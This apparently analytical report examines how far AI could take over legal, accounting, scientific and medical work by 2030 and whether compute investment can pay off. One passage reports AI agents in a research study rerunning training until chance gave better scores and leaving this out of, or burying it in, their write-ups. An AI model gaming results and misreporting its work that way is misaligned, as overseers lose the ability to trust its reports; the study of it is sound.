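Requiring a professional's signature could slow deployment by keeping a professional involved in every piece of work. It could also speed deployment up, because clients and courts know whom to blame and one person can take responsibility for a lot of AI work. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how long the checking takes.

A tenth of American lawyers' work is about 227 million hours a year. If AI did that work and a lawyer could check five hours' worth of it in thirty minutes, checking all of it would take about 23 million hours, or 1 per cent of the profession's time. If checking five hours' worth took four hours, the total would be 182 million hours, or 8 per cent. The profession could supply either amount, but in the second case AI would save so little time that most firms would not bother using it.

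Courts have ruled that a nominal signature is not enough. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a New York case in which a lawyer let others use his login to file papers that he had neither written nor reviewed. The court penalised him because he could not delegate his duties under Rule 11. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined two lawyers over invented authorities. The judge did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it, but still found that he had broken the rules of professional conduct.

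The duty to read cited cases limits how many briefs one litigator can handle. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each of 60 cited cases needs ten hours to check a brief, whoever wrote it. AI could still find the cases and write the brief, but it would save her much less time than on a routine contract, where she can compare the draft with a standard form.

Signature requirements matter even less to whether AI can do a tenth of accountants' work, because so much of that work doesn't need a signature. That tenth is 350 million hours a year, which could come from bookkeeping, monthly accounts and simple tax returns. APEX-Accounting suggests that errors of judgment are a bigger obstacle in these tasks than the law. Audits face both obstacles, because the audit partner is responsible for the opinion and can't tell from a tidy file whether the model has recorded the purchase of a machine as a repair.

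## Scientists: proofs, experiments and open-ended research

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so mathematicians can be certain of AI's work in a way that audit partners can't. Most other sciences lack such a check. Researchers may need weeks of experiments to judge a new method of training AI, and years of trials to judge a new drug. AI has solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but in the summer of 2026 it still failed at research questions that small teams of AI researchers had answered.

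### Hundreds of mathematical results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 groups of mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent.

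In one of the manuscripts, OpenAI proposed a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two items, and choosing a value for one item fixes the value of the other. It states that distinguishing puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists had already shown that, if the conjecture was true, many practical problems have no fast method for finding even a nearly optimal solution.

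A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The solution took about 88 hours, plus another 17 to put it in a form that a computer could check, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Progress had been fast. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found existing papers that contained the answers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

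If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of those it received. That success rate would be unacceptable in accounting, but it can be good enough in mathematics if failed attempts cost little and are easy to recognise. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to ten long-open problems at about $2,000, or $200 each. At that price, 4,000 attempts would cost $800,000, or roughly $2,150 for each of the 372 groups, which is about what a junior researcher earns in two weeks.

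### Why machine-checked proofs are easy to use

The checking relies on Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. A gap in the argument or a wrong sign makes the proof fail, so the reader doesn't have to trust the author or even follow the argument.

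People still have to check that the formal theorem states what they meant. Suppose a theorem states that every flow of a certain kind stays smooth, but the definition of that kind accidentally excludes all flows. The theorem is then trivially true because it applies to no flows, and Lean accepts its proof. Finding such mistakes takes expertise, but the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

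Suppose a mathematician needs 40 hours to check an ordinary proof and four hours to check a formal statement. Checking 4,000 attempted proofs would take 160,000 hours, or 80 working years. If Lean rejected the failures and left 372 statements to check, that would take about 1,500 hours, or nine months. This saving in time is the main reason mathematicians could use AI on a large scale before its success rate is high.

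OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification in Lean, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument and in a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others.

Mathematicians have taken up AI quickly. The share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* by Tara Abrishami of Epoch AI. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

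### Two tests of open-ended research

A proof answers a question that someone has already stated exactly. In most research, scientists also have to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do this. They took a research question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle.

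An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and a separate budget for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing systems. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled those the human authors had started with.

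The agents went wrong when they had to judge their results. They rejected good ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then refined a weak finding when they should have started again. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

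*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower task set by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent if we ignore how much its method slowed training. This small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training also fell short, as did Fable 5 when given the full text. A lack of ideas therefore can't be the only problem, because the models also struggled to carry out an idea they already had.

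Sol and Fable 5 also exaggerated their results. Each repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If a method's score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, so even a useless method can look good. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

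Kirgis and colleagues found much more honest reporting. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had inflated its results in Epoch AI's study, also dropped such claims when the researchers repeated one of their projects with it. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch AI's task rewarded a higher score. A laboratory would have to check an agent's findings in either case, but for different faults.

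These are small studies, and the reviewers in the first one knew that AI had written the papers. Several of its researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with stronger models. The results come from models that their developers have since replaced, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

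AI does much better when people set the measure of success. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and data, gave an agent 11,000 hours of chip time to find the best mixture of data for training a small model that interprets images. The agent's mixture raised the average score to 62.8 per cent, from 58.8 per cent for the best mixture that people had found in more than 200,000 hours of chip time.

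Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI models compete to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others, but no model produced a fundamentally new method. Such gains support the forecast that AI will speed up AI research, although people still had to choose the goal.

### From a hypothesis to a drug

Laboratory scientists depend on equipment and living things as well as reasoning. A drug usually begins with the hypothesis that blocking a particular protein will slow a disease. Chemists design and make a molecule to block it, then test the molecule in cells and animals. If it seems safe, doctors give it to a few people, then to a larger group to find a suitable dose, and finally to enough patients to show whether it works.

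| Stage | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | Searching papers and data, designing candidates | Making and testing the best candidates |
| Tests in cells and animals | Planning and analysis | Cells and animals have to grow and respond |
| Early trials in people | Trial design and paperwork | Doctors raise doses gradually and watch for side effects |
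| Phase 3, the large final trials | Finding patients, analysing results | The disease changes at its own pace |
| Approval | Drafting the application | The regulator's review |

Insilico Medicine says that rentosertib, its drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has come further through these stages than any other drug from generative AI. AI helped choose the protein to target and design the molecule, and the company had a candidate by February 2021, after about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the 18 on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The groups were too small to show whether the drug works.

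Insilico gave the drug to the first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if things go well, or between September 2029 and September 2030. The whole process would then have taken ten or eleven years. If AI had found the molecule in an afternoon instead of 18 months, the process would have been only about a seventh shorter.

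Simple statistics show why a trial can't just be shorter. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial that compares two groups needs approximately this many patients in each:

patients per group = 16 × (variation between patients ÷ difference between the groups)²

Suppose untreated patients lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year, a drug halves the loss, and individual results vary by 250 millilitres (one standard deviation). After a year the groups differ by 100 millilitres, so each group needs 16 × (250/100)², or 100 patients. After three months they differ by only 25 millilitres, so each group needs 1,600 patients. The three-month trial needs sixteen times as many patients as the one-year trial, and it would still miss side effects that appear later.

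AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate to two in ten, companies would need to test only five candidates for each approved drug instead of ten, even if every trial took as long as before. Rentosertib is a single drug, so its results can't show whether AI raises the success rate.

### What automated laboratories can do

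Robots can speed up experiments that are short and repetitive. In 2023 A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 materials that computer calculations had predicted. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays, while software chose the next recipe. A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made 41 of the materials in 17 days.

Other chemists re-examined the X-ray results and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had worked well, but the software had probably mistaken known compounds for new ones. The accounting models that found the right file but misread it had the same weakness.

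A language model can now direct such a laboratory. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested them in six rounds, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The process reduced the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent. People still handled the chemicals that went into the machines.

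The experiment was suited to automation because each test was small, the robots could run thousands, and cost and yield gave a clear score. Few laboratories can automate work such as dissecting mice or collecting samples from a river. Even where suitable robots exist, a university has to buy and maintain them.

### Science without a licence

Scientists don't need a licence, so anyone may prove a theorem, analyse public data or propose a drug. Some experiments require permission, particularly those on people and animals or with dangerous materials, but the rules are the same whether a person or an AI system designed the experiment. AI can therefore spread through much of science without the kind of waiver that Utah gives companies in medicine.

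Money is a more common limit. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher who uses coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. The heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is more than most universities pay a researcher who has just finished a doctorate. Prices for a given level of ability may fall, but a laboratory with a fixed grant has to choose between AI, equipment and staff.

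Access to data is another limit. A model can read published papers, but drug companies keep many failed experiments private, and researchers often leave practical details out of their papers. Without this information, an agent may repeat an experiment that has already failed at a company.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Scientists rely on other scientists to check their results, and AI has made the number of papers grow much faster than the number of people who can read them. The preprint repository arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, as Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in the next two years. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

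On 1 October arXiv began limiting how many papers each author can submit. The limit is two a month, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* Authors also risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026).

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that AI-written papers sometimes explain their arguments very badly, even when the results are right. Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct, but this doesn't help anyone apply its ideas to another problem. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns that AI's arguments are hard to tell from correct proofs and put more pressure on reviewers, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against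 unchecked AI use*.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. Its committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under the authors' names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Despite the new rules, the conference had 1,665 submissions by November, compared with about 800 at the two previous conferences.

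The video requirement will slow AI's use even if every proof is correct, because someone has to learn each proof well enough to explain it. If that takes 40 hours, a full-time researcher can present about 50 AI-written results a year, however many a model can produce. Other fields may need similar rules, since Lean can't check a biology paper, for example.

AI reviewers might relieve some of the pressure, but nobody yet knows whether they can recognise good research. The reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents built for themselves never recommended acceptance. That was right for two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Human reviewers are inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

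### Which scientific work could pass a tenth first

AI will most likely be deployed at scale first in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It contributed substantially to 6 per cent of mathematics preprints in August, before OpenAI's large release. But many researchers in these fields are not among the 1.2 million scientists counted at the start, partly because American statistics put mathematicians and computer scientists in another category. AI could therefore transform both fields while doing far less than a tenth of the work of the scientists in that count.

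AI research inside the leading companies has probably passed the threshold already. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. If an agent-workday means eight hours of running, AI does a tenth of the total work as long as each agent hour produces as much acceptable work as a human does in about two minutes. The agents rarely do high-level planning, which fits the failures in open-ended research.

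Most scientists work in laboratories, hospitals, government offices and the field. Suppose a biologist spends 40 per cent of her week reading, writing, programming and analysing data. If AI did a quarter of that work, it would cover a tenth of her hours without doing any of her experiments. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This shows that biologists are willing to use AI, though it doesn't measure how many hours of their work AI replaced.

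AI could therefore do more than a tenth of the work across much of science before 2030 by taking on routine data analysis and programming. Automated experiments will probably take longer, because laboratories have to buy robots and redesign their methods around them. Choosing research directions and running clinical trials will likely remain mostly human work even longer. A biologist in 2030 might hand AI four hours of work a week without shortening experiments that depend on how fast mice grow.

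## Whether investment and computing capacity would keep pace with demand

The work that biologists, lawyers and accountants hand to AI runs on chips bought in advance, and much of the money for them comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. These companies' capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. To earn this money back, they need far more paying customers than AI has today.

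### How expected revenue becomes capacity

A cloud company estimates what customers will pay for AI in a few years and orders chips and buildings to match. Once the new data centre opens, the company learns from its sales whether the estimate was right and uses that to plan its next orders.

Companies can wait a long time for computing capacity. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana, but the leases begin in 2028 and 2029. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

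If a new site takes three years and its chips take one, a company that wants the site running in January 2030 must commit to the building by January 2027 and order the chips by January 2029. Capacity in 2030 therefore depends largely on orders placed in 2027 and 2028, when managers will have seen only a year or two more of professional use. Few companies make these decisions, and five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

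### What happens when demand and capacity don't match

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world could produce. It assumes that all of Nvidia's chips of the two newest types at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, ran one large open model. They could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000, roughly the length of a file of several hundred pages. Professional assignments tend to involve long files, which slow output because the model has to reread its stored record of the whole file for each new token. The speed of the memory chips therefore limits how many tokens can be produced.

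Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Its rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold a year, from between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. If demand started at 4 billion and supply at 6 billion, the estimate for medium-length requests, demand would overtake supply in less than five months. If demand started at 200 million and supply at 20 billion, it would take more than four years. The growth rates suggest a shortage, but the starting levels are too uncertain to show when it would begin.

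If computing capacity runs short, AI companies can raise prices or ration their best models. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Law firms and drug companies could outbid most other users, because the human work that AI would save them is expensive.

If demand falls short, the owners of the chips cut prices to keep them in use. Customers gain at first, but the owners still have to pay their lenders and will order fewer chips for later years. Some AI companies have also promised to pay for capacity they may not need. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in the company's October filing to sell shares, and 70 per cent of that amount is non-cancellable.

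### What a year of AI work would cost

A model that writes 50 tokens a second for 2,000 hours, a full working year, produces 360 million tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens, according to Hindustan Times. The year's output would therefore cost $14,400.

The full bill is much larger, because an agent reads far more than it writes. Epoch AI treats 25 input tokens per output token as typical for agents. That ratio would add 9 billion input tokens, or $72,000. AI companies usually charge less for text that the model has already processed in the same job. If nine-tenths of the input were repeated text at a tenth of the price, the input would cost $13,680.

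Suppose also that each job takes two attempts on average, and that a professional spends half an hour checking every five hours' worth of work, as in the example of the lawyer's memo. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts an hour of a software engineer's time at $50 to $100. The table uses the midpoint, $75, so a human working year costs $150,000.

| Cost of one year of AI work | All input at full price | Most input at a discount |
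|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | $14,400 | $14,400 |
| Input tokens | $72,000 | $13,680 |
| A second attempt at every job | $86,400 | $28,080 |
| 200 hours of human checking | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $187,800 | $71,160 |

The AI costs about half as much as the person in one column and a quarter more in the other. So whether it is cheaper depends more on how much the model reads and how often it has to start again than on the $40 price. Where the AI is cheaper, token prices could rise 2.4-fold before the person cost less.

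Actual spending suggests the higher figures are realistic for heavy users. In the full-price column, an eight-hour day without retries costs $346. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and the median OpenAI researcher with coding agents uses twice that.

The calculation also assumes that an hour of the model's running time replaces an hour of a person's. At fifty tokens a second, the model produces 1.44 million tokens in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a person's day of work on METR's software tasks. At the top of that range, a year's output tokens alone would cost $80,000 at Fable 5.2's price.

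Costs per task on published tests look much lower. Running GPT-5 on a programming task that takes a person an hour cost $1 to $10. On Harvey's legal tasks, the cost per passed task (the cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate) was about $35 for OpenAI's Astra for Law and about $553 for Fable 5.2.

The legal figures leave out the work of checking drafts to find the good ones. Astra for Law passes only about one task in five, so a firm would have to check nearly five drafts for each good one. If each check takes half an hour at $75 an hour, checking would cost $180 per good draft, five times the cost of the computing.

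### Running ten million AI workers

Output tokens alone for ten million such workers would cost $144 billion a year. Including second attempts and input tokens at discounted prices, the annual computing bill would be $562 billion, or $1.7 trillion if input tokens were charged at full price.

If all ten million workers ran at once, they would write 500 million tokens a second. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate could have produced that many at the end of 2025 with very long files, and twelve times as many with medium-length ones. If capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, it would be about 450 times as large by the end of 2030. If it only doubled each year, it would be 32 times as large, and ten million workers with very long files would need about 3 per cent of it, or 6 per cent with second attempts.

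Deployment at scale in the four professions in the United States would take much less computing capacity, since a tenth of their hours is the work of about 517,000 people. That work would require 26 million tokens a second, around 5 per cent of the capacity estimated for the end of 2025, even with very long files. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to prevent deployment at scale by 2030, although it could make the work more expensive.

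All these estimates are rough. Some chips are used to train new models rather than run existing ones, and the largest models may need more computing power per token than the open model Epoch AI used. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million.

### How much revenue would pay for the building

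The yearly revenue that an investment needs is:

revenue needed = capital × (required return + 1/lifetime) ÷ operating margin before depreciation

The required return is what investors expect each year, and 1/lifetime is the share of the original cost that the owner must recover each year before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. The margin is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs. With a 10 per cent return and a five-year life, the owner of $700 billion of capital needs 30 per cent of that sum (10 per cent plus 20 per cent), or $210 billion, each year after running costs. At a 60 per cent margin, that requires $350 billion of revenue a year ($210 billion ÷ 0.6).

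| Capital | Return | Lifetime | Margin | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | 10% | 5 years | 60% | $350 billion |
| $730 billion (2026 plans) | 10% | 5 years | 60% | $365 billion |
| $730 billion | 15% | 5 years | 60% | $426 billion |
| $730 billion | 10% | 3 years | 60% | $527 billion |
| $730 billion | 10% | 5 years | 40% | $548 billion |
| $1.73 trillion (2026 and likely 2027 spending) | 10% | 5 years | 60% | $865 billion |

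The formula is slightly strict, because it requires a return on the whole sum even after the owner has recovered part of it. Treating the investment like a loan repaid in equal instalments reduces the first result from $350 billion to $308 billion. A five-year life may also be too short. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. But a chip that still works in its sixth year may earn little, because newer chips do the same job more cheaply.

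Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it invested in the third quarter.

### What AI and cloud companies earn

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It took in another $17 billion in the third quarter. By the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year, up $10 billion in a month, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports.

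OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

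The two companies' combined revenue is running at about $131 billion a year, although they count revenue differently. That is a little over a third of the $365 billion that the 2026 investment needs. If their revenue tripled every year, it would pass $365 billion in late 2027 and $865 billion in the summer of 2028. By then the cloud companies would have invested still more.

Adding cloud revenue to this total would count some money twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI pay much of their revenue to the cloud companies. It is better to compare a cloud business's growth with its own investment. AWS took in $37.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026), or about $150 billion a year. Amazon believes AWS can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. From that base, 40 per cent growth would add $60 billion of yearly revenue in 2027 and another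 $84 billion in 2028.

If AWS receives the same share of Amazon's planned $220 billion of investment for 2026 as it did in the third quarter, it will invest about $143 billion. On the assumptions in the table's first row, this would require $71 billion of extra revenue a year. Amazon's plan roughly pays for itself if revenue grows on schedule. But AWS was growing by only 28 per cent in the first quarter, and Amazon intends to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Other cloud businesses have grown faster, including Microsoft's Azure, which grew by 48 per cent in the third quarter.

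### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extends past trends in AI development to the end of the decade and examines what could stop them. Since 2010, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continues, training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much computing power as training the largest of 2025.

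The cluster of chips for training one such model would cost more than $100 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, and the full report suggests about $200 billion. The largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power stations can generate. Developers could spread a training run over several sites and add off-grid power from gas generators or from solar panels with batteries. Epoch AI concludes that power is unlikely to stop the trend before 2028 and that the problem looks solvable afterwards.

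The report found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030, but identified investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. It also projected that AI companies' revenue would keep tripling each year and exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and revenue has so far been in line with that projection.

Investment can't keep growing at its present rate for long. If the four companies' spending kept rising by 84 per cent a year, it would reach $8.4 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of what the American economy now produces. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that, with AI investment already approaching $1 trillion a year, faster growth in computing capacity would require dramatic economic changes.

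The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they could also train larger models by taking a bigger share. That would leave fewer chips for everyone else, including firms that run smaller models for professional work.

### Shortages of memory, power and money

Memory was one of the main limits on chip production in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027. Processing long files takes a lot of fast memory, so the shortage affects agents working on professional assignments more than chatbots answering short questions.

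Power is already slowing construction, and in March S&P Global (2026) called it the primary constraint. Microsoft and AWS each reported adding a gigawatt or more in the last quarter of 2025. At one gigawatt a quarter, a company would need two and a half years to add the 10 gigawatts that Epoch AI projects for a single training run, even if it gave that run all its new capacity. Epoch AI's conclusion that power won't be a limiting factor before 2028 therefore looks a little optimistic, although companies have kept setting investment records despite the constraint.

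Money may become the tighter limit. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could invest $1.16 trillion in 2027 and spend $163 billion more than they take in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They would have to cover the difference by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on their savings.

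Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned in July that investment plans could threaten the credit quality of these five companies and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). The four largest of the five still have very strong finances, but S&P had already cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk.

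More expensive finance also raises the revenue a data centre must earn. In the table above, raising the required return from 10 to 15 per cent adds $61 billion a year. Anthropic warns in its filing that its suppliers depend on outside finance, and that if they cannot get it they may deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

### The bubble argument and the reply

People who see a bubble point first to spending commitments that far exceed sales. Anthropic has committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade. If most of that is still unpaid, OpenAI will owe roughly $185 billion a year on average, almost four times its annualised revenue. It expects to use up $45 billion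 of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

Some of the money invested in AI companies also returns to the investors as revenue. Amazon and Google own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic and sell it computing power. Nvidia, Micron and other suppliers bought Anthropic shares when it listed in November. If Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spent it all in Google's data centres, Google would report $10 billion of cloud revenue even though no outside customer had paid for AI.

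The Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) attributes the wider fall in AI shares to investors' doubts about whether debt-funded building will pay off quickly enough.

The best reply is that customers are already paying Anthropic's computing bills. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, but by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, which reduced that figure to about $1.70 and pushed the company back into a small operating loss. Even so, it doesn't need its suppliers' investments to cover what it uses today. It must pay $71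 billion of its commitments within a year, which is less than its current annual sales, and it had well over $100 billion in cash before it went public.

Defenders of the boom also argue that demand exceeds supply. GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026) notes that Google Cloud's revenue rose by 82 per cent in the second quarter while its backlog, the value of contracts it has yet to fulfil, nearly quadrupled. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the backlog presumably includes Anthropic's own promises to Google, which depend on Anthropic finding customers later.

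The demand is real but, on balance, doesn't yet justify commitments of this size. After a crash, the existing chips would still work, and their owners would probably sell spare time on them cheaply. AI could do a tenth of the four professions' working hours with a small part of that capacity. A crash would do more damage to training. If companies cancelled their largest clusters in 2027 or 2028, models in 2030 might be less able to complete whole assignments.

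### What professional demand could contribute

The lower estimate above, without human checking, is $56,160 of computing a year for each AI worker. At that price, a tenth of the four professions' work in the United States would bring in about $29 billion a year, or 8 per cent of the revenue needed to pay for the 2026 investment. To earn all of that revenue, AI companies would need 6.5 million full-time AI workers, more than the 5.2 million people who now work in those professions.

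Medicine, law, accounting and science in the United States therefore can't justify the construction alone. The rest of the revenue would have to come from programming, other office work, consumers and other countries. The possible market is large. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that doubling output in a tenth of the tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 1 to 2 per cent. But AI companies would receive only part of that gain, and competition could shrink their share. OpenAI has cut its prices. In a Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times, 59 per cent of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because AI costs were exceeding their budgets.

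Lower prices encourage law firms to use AI but make it harder for data centre owners to recover the cost of building. Building can continue only if usage grows faster than prices fall. If the price of a job halves in a year, customers must buy six times as many jobs for revenue to triple.

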